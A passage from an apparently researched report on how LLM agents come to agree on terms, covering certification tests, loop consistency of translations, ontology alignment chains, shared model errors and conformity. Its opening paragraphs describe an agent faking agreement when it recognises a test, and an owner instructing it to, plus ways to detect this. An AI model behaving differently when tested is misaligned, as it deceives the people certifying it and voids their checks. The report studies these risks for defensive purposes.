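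Certificates between pairs of agents don't automatically extend to a group. Suppose agents A and B contradict each other on 5 percent of events, and so do B and C. If no agent is ever neutral, A and C can contradict each other on up to 10 percent. If B is sometimes neutral, the rate can be higher, because A and C can contradict each other on those events without either contradicting B. Each pair therefore needs its own comparison, but the agents can judge one set of events once and use those judgments for every comparison.

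The procedure also assumes that agents answer honestly. An agent could pretend to agree during the test and then use its own reading afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues think this is probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, foresee its consequences and stay consistent throughout. But the agent's owner can do most of that planning. A supplier that profits from an ambiguous price term could instruct its agent to give the expected verdicts on anything that looks like a test. Unannounced tests, which they suggest for more capable agents, would make this harder, as would comparing the verdicts with real invoices.

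In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which some agents are dishonest. When agents gave their reasons in free text, the honest ones differed so much in wording and content that an embedding-based filter could not reliably pick out manipulated reasons. A stricter output schema reduced the differences among honest agents about twenty-fold, while the manipulated reasons deviated as much as before. A fixed format can therefore make dishonest answers easier to detect, but it can't establish that the honest agents are right.

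## Can translations that each look right still contradict one another?

Three agents can hold contradictory records even if every pair has checked the translation between its terms. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) sets out when this can happen and how to detect it. Heng works at a company, Tote AI, and takes much of the mathematics from older work on databases and networks.

One example follows the length of a beam through three agents:

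1. A design agent converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres.
2. A fabrication agent converts the millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches.
3. A cost agent correctly converts 40 inches back to metres, which gives 1.016 metres.

Every message would pass a schema that requires a number and a unit, and 40 inches is close enough to the correct 39.37 to look plausible. Converting back and forth between two agents doesn't reveal the error, because 40 times 25 is 1,000 again. The error appears only when the value has gone around the full loop of agents.

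### Every loop has to close

Heng's condition covers reversible translations, which lose no information. They are consistent exactly when every loop returns the starting value. For units of length, let *f*ᵢⱼ be the factor that converts agent *i*'s numbers into agent *j*'s. The factors are consistent if each agent *i* can have a number *u*ᵢ, the beam's length in its own unit, such that

*f*ᵢⱼ = *u*ⱼ / *u*ᵢ

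The factors around a loop of three agents then multiply to (*u*₂/*u*₁) × (*u*₃/*u*₂) × (*u*₁/*u*₃) = 1, because every *u* cancels. The factors for the beam multiply to 1000 × 1/25 × 0.0254 = 1.016, so no single length fits all three records.

Translations that agree around a closed loop can still be wrong. If the cost agent also counted 25 millimetres to the inch, it would turn 40 inches into exactly 1 metre, and a workshop with an ordinary ruler would still cut the beam too long. A loop that fails to close doesn't show which translation is wrong.

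A network can contain a huge number of loops, but a program doesn't have to follow them all:

1. It picks just enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop. Such a set of links is a spanning tree.
2. It gives one agent a value other than zero and translates it along the tree until every agent has a value.
3. For each remaining link, it translates the value at one end and compares the result with the value at the other end.

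The number of comparisons needed is links − agents + groups, where a group is a set of agents linked to one another, directly or through other agents, and to no agent outside the set. For the beam, this is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Seven agents that are all linked to each other have 21 links and 1,172 loops, but 21 − 7 + 1 = 15 comparisons are enough. If the translations do more than multiply by a factor, the program has to compare whole translations instead of single values.

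Heng compared the spanning-tree method with others by planting one error in each of 600 artificial networks. Checks of single agents or single links found none of the errors. Checking all loops of up to six links found 66 percent, and checking randomly chosen loops found 95 percent. The spanning-tree method found every error, as the theorem guarantees.

Contradictory translations are unlikely to cancel out by luck. *What a collective can hold in common* (2026) proves that if each link in a connected network carries one of *g* possible translations, chosen at random, the probability that the network is consistent is 1/*g*ᵇ, where *b* is the number of comparisons. For the seven agents and two possible translations, that is 1 in 32,768. Real translations are mostly right rather than random, so real networks should be consistent much more often.

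### Why pairwise checks are enough in a tree

If the links between agents form a tree, there are no loops, so there is nothing left to compare. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved a broader theorem for databases in the early 1980s, which covers any rules that agents have to satisfy together. If the agents' overlaps form a tree, rules that agree pairwise are consistent as a whole. This is because one can choose values for one agent, then for its neighbours, and so on outwards, and each new agent has to fit only one agent that already has values. In a loop, the last agent has to fit two neighbours, which may require different things.

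Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agree that they treat tax in prices the same way, and the supplier's agent and a bookkeeping agent agree that they do too. But the buyer's agent and the bookkeeping agent agree that their treatments differ. Any two of these agreements can hold together, but all three can't. Checking slightly larger groups of agreements doesn't always reveal such a contradiction. In a ring of ten agents with nine "same" agreements and one "different", any nine of the agreements can hold together, but all ten can't.

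The agents can miss such a contradiction because they compared what was possible, not what each of them does. If each agent stated whether its prices include tax, at least one pair would notice that its agreement was false.

Designers can also avoid loops by having every agent reconcile its terms only with a central agent that holds all the shared fields. This tree structure prevents contradictions but not mistakes, and it removes a chance to notice them, a drawback Heng doesn't mention. For example, if the cost agent never converted inches back to metres, nothing would contradict the 40 inches.

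Probabilities from separate language-model calls can also be incoherent when combined, even if each call is coherent by itself. *Bounding Compositional Incoherence in Foundation Models* tested 1,876 combinations across four models and found that between 33 and 94 percent were incoherent, depending on how the questions were related. These figures count any deviation from coherence, however small.

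### Chains of "same as" links

In ontologies, a chain of "same as" links can merge two distinct concepts of one ontology. Take the supplier whose "net price" excludes tax and whose "unit price" includes it, and the buyer whose "unit price" excludes it. Both now trade through a marketplace that has a term "item price". Three alignments connect them:

- the supplier's "net price" is the same as the buyer's "unit price"
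- the buyer's "unit price" is the same as the marketplace's "item price"
- the marketplace's "item price" is the same as the supplier's "unit price"

Each link looks reasonable if the marketplace's definition doesn't mention tax. But together the links imply that the supplier's price without tax is the same as its price with tax.

Public data on the web has had this problem for years. Many "same as" links there connect things that aren't identical, as de Melo pointed out in *Not Quite the Same*. In *Constructing and Cleaning Identity Graphs in the LOD Cloud*, Raad, Beek and colleagues (2020) describe a collection of more than 500 million such links, which together imply 35 billion links. The largest linked group has 177,794 names that should all refer to one thing, including names for Albert Einstein, basketball, Coca-Cola and Italy.

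A few wrong links can put names for different things in the same group. Wang, Raad and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Large Integrated Identity Graphs using the Unique Name Assumption*, checked 28 smaller groups by hand. Between 1.6 and 10 percent of the links were wrong, depending on how one counts names that were too unclear to judge. But 47 to 68 percent of random pairs of names from the same group referred to different things. The share of wrong pairs is so much higher because a single wrong link between two correct groups of 100 names each creates 10,000 wrong pairs.

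Heng looked for such chains in the conference test of the OAEI, the yearly evaluation of ontology matching. According to OAEI (2025), the test has seven ontologies and an alignment for each of the 21 pairs, so each matching system produces a whole network. Heng counted cases in which a chain equated two entities of the same ontology even though each alignment looked one-to-one. From 2018 to 2024, 23 of 45 networks contained at least one such case, with affected networks every year. In 2025, five of seven systems produced such networks. A typical chain merged "Author" with its own subclass, "Author_of_paper". Checking only loops of three ontologies would have found 78 percent of the 2025 cases.

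### Warnings and proven errors

These counts rely on the unique-name assumption, that two names in the same source refer to different things. If both names in a pair refer to the same thing, a chain that joins them is correct. OWL, the usual language for web ontologies, doesn't make this assumption, so a reasoning program detects a contradiction only if someone has stated that the two concepts differ.

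The assumption often fails on the web, where one source may have several names for the same thing because of redirects, different character encodings or old versions. Wang and colleagues found that the simple form of the assumption held for only 78 percent of sources, rising to about 90 percent with exceptions for redirects, encodings and dead addresses. In their sample, pairs that violated the simple form were less likely to be wrong (33 to 50 percent) than random pairs from the same groups.

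Carefully built ontologies have fewer accidental duplicates, so a flagged chain is probably a better signal in them. Heng compared the 2025 chains with the OAEI's reference answers. Of the correspondences on flagged chains, 41.7 percent were missing from the reference, compared with 27.0 percent of the others. A missing correspondence isn't necessarily wrong, because the reference is incomplete. But the difference also appeared in the older networks. Correspondences on chains were missing more often than the others in 21 of those networks and less often in 2.

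OAEI applies a related rule to single pairs of ontologies, that an alignment should not create new relations among the concepts of one ontology. All seven systems broke this rule in 2025. OAEI warns that some of these violations may be false alarms, since a new relation can be true even if the original ontology never stated it. Even merging "Author" and "Author_of_paper" may be harmless at a conference where every author has written a paper.

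Kutz, Normann and colleagues, in *Chinese Whispers and Connected Alignments*, describe an alignment error that software could prove. A matching program equated "endurant" (roughly, an object as opposed to an event) in one ontology with "physical endurant" in a second and "non-physical endurant" in a third. Each alignment was consistent by itself. Together they merged all three concepts into one that, as a theorem prover can show, nothing could belong to. Dropping either alignment removed the contradiction.

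### Agents that each see one pair

Heng also tested whether agents create such conflicts when they review alignments. The language model GPT-6 Sol decided which correspondences to keep in 40 tasks from real OAEI data, each containing a hidden conflict. In one version, a single agent was given all the candidates and the rules about chains and unique names. In the others, a separate agent reviewed each pair of ontologies without seeing the rest, and a program merged the results. F1 scores here range from 0 to 1.

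| Set-up | Tasks with a conflict left | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full view | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Split views, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check of each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The pairwise check found nothing, because no conflict lay within a single pair. The network check found all nine conflicts and raised no false alarms on 20 other tasks that had none. But its repairs deleted more than necessary, because the program sent each flagged chain to every agent responsible for a link in it, and each agent deleted its own link. The agents removed 47 correspondences, although one deletion per conflict would have been enough. Since the check changed only nine tasks, F1 in those tasks must have fallen by about 0.10 on average.

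Heng proves that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard for a simple kind of network, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. That difficulty doesn't explain the loss in this test, because a program could have had one agent choose which link to delete. The 9 in 40 figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work, because Heng selected tasks that already contained a conflict.

Companies that don't want to share their ontologies can't let one agent see them all. The network check uses only the list of links and which ontology each term belongs to, so a neutral party could run it without seeing any definitions.

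### Facts that no agent can see

Closing every loop doesn't help if the agents lack a fact they need. In the order for 100 euros, the correct total is 120 euros if the price excludes tax and 100 if it includes tax. A supplier's agent with no information about tax can't tell which case applies, and any total it gives would be wrong in one of them.

Heng states the general condition as a theorem. Let *S*(*y*) be all the situations in which an agent would see *y*, and let *C*(*x*) be the actions that are valid in situation *x*. An agent can always choose a valid action exactly when, for every *y*, the situations in *S*(*y*) have at least one valid action in common:

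⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *x* in *S*(*y*)

Longer reasoning can't solve this problem, nor can a second agent working from the same message. Anything the agents write to each other is computed from what they already have, so it is the same in both situations. Asking the buyer's agent helps if that agent knows the answer, because the reply is new information. Asking is also valid in both situations, so an agent that is allowed to ask still has a valid next step, though asking delays it.

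If *k* situations look the same and each needs a different action, guessing at random succeeds with probability at most 1/*k* in the worst case. An extra field with *b* bits raises this limit to 1/⌈*k*/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. A yes-or-no field for tax is therefore too small for three kinds of price, such as without tax, with tax, and with tax and shipping, because at least two kinds have to share an answer. The limit in this case is one half.

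Heng illustrated the theorem with 40 tasks based on revision logs. In each log of 60 events, three teams change a shared setting, undo changes or reapply them, and the agent has to name the current version. The last event is one of three operations, each of which leads to a different version. GPT-6 Sol solved all 40 tasks in every set-up when it could see the last event. The table shows the results when that event was hidden and guessing would solve about 13 of the 40.

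| Help for the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that couldn't read the hidden event | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that could read it | 40 of 40 |
| A sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the low scores differs significantly from guessing. The model could only guess in those cases, because the three possible logs looked identical once the last event was hidden. The sentence in the last row reveals the answer. The result with the tool that could read the event is more informative, because the model had to look up the missing fact and work out what followed from it.

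Without the fact, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so a developer could have it ask a question whenever its confidence is low. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 without the fact solved at most 6 of 80 new tasks, which is worse than guessing. In 76 tasks, it named the version from before the hidden event. A receiver that doesn't know whether a price includes tax may likewise assume the same convention every time, and its errors then won't average out.

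Agents need to see the relevant fact, but seeing it is not always enough. In another of Heng's tests, a team of agents could run at most 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs without a shared counter, and in four of five runs with a live count in view. The violations stopped when a program blocked the twenty-first command, or when each agent had its own quota.

### Which fields a message needs

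A schema helps with missing information only if it requires someone to supply the missing fact. A mandatory tax field does this when the sender knows the tax treatment. A shared definition can do the same without a field, because the message then fits only one situation.

Finding the smallest set of fields that is always sufficient is also NP-hard, but Heng describes a practical way to find a sufficient set. A program searches for pairs of situations that look the same in the current fields but allow different actions. When it finds a pair, it adds the field that distinguishes the two situations with the least overhead, then searches again until no such pairs remain. Finally, it removes any field it can without creating another such pair.

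Heng tried this on 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed over time, without any language model. The method needed an average of 3.5 of about 12 possible fields, and each rule change made another field necessary. Updating only the rules blocked 2,618 valid purchases, while updating neither the rules nor the fields let through 3,961 invalid ones. In 50 projects, a late rule depended on a purchasing freeze that none of the fields recorded. The program reported that no choice of fields was sufficient, so someone would have had to add a new field and find a source for it.

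## Can agents agree on a meaning and still be wrong?

Two agents that never contradict each other can still use a term in a way that the people relying on them would reject. The certification procedure in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* compares agents only with each other, so it can't detect a mistake they share.

In the substation example, engineers also call a substation "stable" when it can't yet carry a full load. Suppose the grid agent and the communications agent both take the term to mean "safe at full load", and judge 60 substations:

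| Substations | Number | Both agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and cleared for full load | 20 | assent | assent |
| Without power | 20 | dissent | dissent |
| Within limits but fragile | 20 | dissent | assent |

With no contradictions in 60 comparisons, the upper bound on the contradiction rate is 4.3 percent, so the term passes at a 5 percent threshold. But both agents are wrong about every fragile substation, which make up a third of the test. This becomes dangerous when an engineer reports that Substation 7 is stable, because both agents take this as clearance for a full load, and neither objects when the other tells residents to use power normally.

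If neither agent is ever neutral, a contradiction occurs exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. With error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and a share *b* of events on which both are wrong,

contradiction rate = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

In the example, this is 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. When two agents contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a low contradiction rate shows only that they make nearly the same mistakes.

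What counts as a mistake depends on the term. Engineers can measure whether a substation can carry a full load, because that is a fact about the world. Whether "price: 100" includes tax depends on what the trading partners agreed. In both cases, the check has to come from outside the pair of agents.

### An experiment in learning to agree

Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2021), in *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies*, measured agreement and correctness separately. Their agents were simple classifiers rather than language models, and had to choose the right decision for each object in a small artificial world. An object was a combination of three to five yes-or-no properties, such as whether it can move or has sharp nails. Each run went as follows:

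1. Each agent saw the correct decisions for 10, 30 or 50 percent of the objects. It learned a decision tree from them, which software turned into an ontology.
2. Two randomly chosen agents each classified a batch of objects and received a payoff, the number they got right.
3. They compared their decisions on one random object.
4. If they disagreed, the agent with the lower payoff asked for the other's definition and changed its own ontology to adopt the other's decision.

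In one illustration, an agent that has learned to hunt anything with eyes meets another that would leave a lion alone. If the first agent has the lower payoff, it splits things with eyes into two categories. It now leaves alone those that can move and have sharp nails, and still hunts the rest.

Bourahla and colleagues did 5,400 runs, each with 40,000 repetitions of steps 2 to 4. At first, about half of the interactions failed because the agents disagreed, but over whole runs about 1 percent did. Average accuracy rose from 56 to 79 percent, so by the end the agents nearly always agreed but still misjudged about one object in five. The table shows percentages by group size.

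| Agents | Agreement over the whole run | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 57 | 61 |
| 5 | 100 | 56 | 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 56 | 80 |
| 20 | 99 | 56 | 88 |
| 40 | 96 | 56 | 94 |

Pairs of agents reached agreement fastest but learned the least. Once two agents agree about an object, nothing prompts either to reconsider it. A larger group takes longer to agree, so a correct decision held by a few agents has more time to spread.

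These worlds were unusually hard because the correct decisions were random, so an agent could not infer them from a pattern. On a real dataset about animals, even pairs of agents reached 95 percent accuracy.

In 3.5 percent of the runs, the agents ended up less accurate than they began, and 141 of these 189 runs involved only two agents. Suppose one agent is wrong only about lions and the other only about apples. If the batch includes apples but no lions, the agent that is wrong about lions gets the higher payoff. If the two then disagree about a lion, the other agent gives up its correct decision, and with only two agents, no other agent can restore it.

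The agents had different ontologies at the end of about 91 percent of the runs, but they could still reach the same decision using different properties. These differences were harmless here because the test covered every possible combination of properties. Elsewhere, two definitions may agree on every case anyone has seen and then differ on a new one, as the two meanings of "Yugoslavia" did in 1991.

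The agents got information about the truth from the environment's payoff that they could not have learned from each other. Bourahla and colleagues didn't run the experiment without the payoff, but they varied its quality. When the batches covered 80 percent of all objects instead of 20 percent, the number of runs that lost accuracy fell from 84 to 13.

### Conventions with no right answer

Language models can reach agreement without any outside evidence. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two random agents independently picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each remembered only its last five games. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth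 round.

All the letters were equally good, but groups chose some far more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game and 56.3 percent in their third. The model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed games in which it had played M and then Q, it chose M 85 percent of the time, but after playing Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can also override a preference that individual agents have.

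Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. The models may be reproducing published results from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models treated the game as having a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters, and the group would never have agreed. The reply is convincing on this point, but whether the strategy emerged during play or came from training data, the agents' agreement on M is not evidence that M is correct.

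The network connecting the agents can also affect which word they agree on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents using programs that imitate the choices of four language models. With the GPT-4o program, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5 percent of runs when any two agents could meet, but "short" won in at least 94.5 percent when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and word pair.

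All these games concern which word agents choose, not what they take it to mean. If two companies' agents settle on "delivery address" instead of "ship-to address", nobody is worse off. But if they settled in the same way on whether prices include tax, they could agree and still be wrong, because a contract may already specify the answer.

### Meanings that models share with each other

Evidence on whether models share people's meanings is mixed. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and for most expressions their numbers were close to the human averages. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. If one agent tells another that a delay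 is "possible", both may plan for a higher risk than the person who wrote the report had in mind. But people also disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50, and the models varied more on it than on any other expression.

The gap is much wider for abstract nouns such as "justice". In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the replies into types, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared the mix for each noun with the mix in human replies. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models' replies were considerably more similar to one another than to people's replies.

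Two speakers can have different associations with "justice" and still apply the word to the same cases. The models also did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the dimensions and asked for ratings, and the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. This suggests a written definition should name the features that matter instead of relying on what a word brings to mind.

Agents may also differ from people in how they ordinarily use words. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared how agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and people in matching online communities used the same concepts. The differences were largest in communities about personal experience and philosophy. Agents' order messages don't closely resemble the posts in either kind of community.

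### Wrong answers in common

Much more research concerns agents' answers to questions than the meanings they agree on. That research is still relevant to meaning, because agents deciding whether "stable" applies to a substation are also answering a question. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two routes to false consensus, in which agents agree on an incorrect conclusion. Agents with the same model or training may make the same mistake separately, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, or agents may give up a correct answer to match the others, which they call conformity bias.

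Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may not make those mistakes any easier to detect.

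Voting does little to correct mistakes of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

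both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36. They will both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this figure to 8.2 percent, while keeping *ρ* at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Choosing more accurate models can therefore help more than choosing more diverse ones.

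Their measurements on 15 open-weight models show the same pattern. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. They also tested probes, small programs that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing probes on models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another kind of probe, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

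Agents also influence each other. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time, and 16.7 percent of the time when the participants supposedly belonged to the model's own group. Having the models reason step by step first cut the 13.3 percent rate to 6.7 percent. Encouraging accuracy may not be enough. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong.

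Agents sometimes change their answers without being influenced by other agents, and conforming sometimes corrects a mistake. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions where the copies initially disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the copies changed 37 percent of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29.3 percent to another copy's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

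Full discussion, in which the copies also saw each other's reasoning, produced the same majority-vote accuracy as reconsidering alone (77.35 percent) but used 57 percent more tokens. Discussion helps only if at least one agent starts with the right answer. When Hao and colleagues controlled what the other four agents said, accuracy was 5.6 percent if none of them was right and 89.2 percent if three were. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise found that a debate's success depends on whether agents can overturn a wrong consensus.

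GPT-4o and many of the other models in these tests are now old, so current agents may conform less. The step-by-step results also suggest this.

### Does a shared schema spread mistakes?

Critics can use these findings to argue against shared schemas and definitions. If ten agents share one definition of a term, a mistake in it affects all of them without causing disagreement, whereas a mistake in one agent's own definition affects only that agent and soon leads to a disagreement. The table assumes that each definition has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that agents follow their definitions.

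| | Ten private definitions | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that most are wrong | 0.015% | 10% |
| Does a mistake cause disagreement? | almost always | never |

Sharing a definition doesn't change the average number of wrong agents. Mistakes happen less often but affect more agents at once, and there is no disagreement to reveal them. Similarly, the pairs of agents in Bourahla and colleagues' work permanently lost correct decisions because no third agent remembered them.

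This argument is weak where it assumes that agents interpret terms independently. Agents without a shared definition still rely on what their models learned in training, and evidence from models' answers suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. Ten agents that each interpret a term privately may therefore all use the same unwritten definition. Private definitions can also cause misunderstandings wherever they differ.

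Defenders of shared definitions can reply that anyone can inspect a common definition, and that one correction fixes it for everyone. For example, Peppol's definition of an order price includes "taxes" but excludes "TAX", and any reader can notice the contradiction and propose better wording. That isn't possible when an interpretation exists only in the weights of ten models.

People can inspect and correct a written shared definition, but only if somebody takes the trouble to do so. When all the agents follow the same bad definition, they don't contradict each other, so nothing prompts anyone to inspect it. After a correction, the old and new meanings are both in use until every agent has loaded the new version and acts on it. Two copies of one model may also misread a good definition in the same way. A shared definition is therefore safer than an unwritten common habit if its owner tests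 it against real cases. If nobody tests it, it may be more dangerous than letting agents use different private definitions.

### Which reading should prevail?

When two agents disagree about a term, the entrenchment rule in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* favours the interpretation of the agent with more assents and dissents in total. If both agents have judged the same events, that is the one that was neutral less often. An agent that guesses when sensor readings are incomplete would therefore prevail over one that stays neutral.

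The naming-game experiments give another reason for caution, because persistent agents can prevail without being right. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival letter, and a large enough minority of them converted the whole group. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letters. In Passaro and colleagues' most unequal network, the median share required was 16 percent when these agents were placed at random but only 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions. The best-connected agents in that network took part in about 12 times as many interactions as the least connected. If verdicts accumulate with interactions, entrenchment would give the most authority to the positions from which a few stubborn or hostile agents can most easily change a convention.

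Precedent is a sensible rule for arbitrary labels. If either name for an address would do, keeping the one with more past uses means changing fewer records. For a term like "stable", Bourahla and colleagues' rule is better, because it favours the agent that did better on a task with known answers. Even that rule sometimes led to the wrong choice when the task covered few objects, so the task should include cases like the one in dispute.

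### Finding mistakes that agents share

The evidence best supports testing agents on cases with known answers. The certification test can do this if it compares each agent's verdicts with a grid engineer's instead of with the other agent's. The same formula then gives an upper limit on how often the agent is wrong, not just on how often it disagrees with the other agent. The engineer has to judge at least 52 events per term, and a random sample may miss the relevant cases. If 2 percent of substations are fragile, a random sample of 52 has a 35 percent chance of containing none. The test should therefore deliberately include cases on which plausible readings of the term differ.

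Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier check that needs no answer key. The check presents each model with a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. With text answers, the check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted. But it would not expose the misreading of "stable", because agents that consistently take the word to mean "safe at full load" would not contradict themselves.

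Independent definitions are a weaker remedy if language models write them. Using models from different families barely reduced shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, although those tests concerned factual claims rather than definitions. People with different jobs may be a better source. A grid engineer and a press officer would probably define "stable" differently, and the difference would reveal the problem before an outage. Each person should write a definition before seeing the others, since Hao and colleagues' agents often changed their answers once they saw the alternatives.

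Recording the source of each term makes a mistake easier to trace, but it doesn't make the definition correct. If an entry lists a crisis message template as the source of "stable", an engineer can see that the definition wasn't written for controlling a grid. The engineer can also see when two apparently independent definitions rest on the same document. The source needs its own mandatory field because notes on where information came from were the first to disappear from short summaries in Wang, Goyal and colleagues' handoff experiment.

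Human review is the most expensive check per term, so it makes sense to reserve it for terms that trigger actions with serious consequences, such as restoring power or paying an invoice. Reviewers can also make mistakes, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. An engineer who sees that two agents both judged a substation "not stable" may simply confirm it, so reviewers should record their own verdict before they see what the agents decided.
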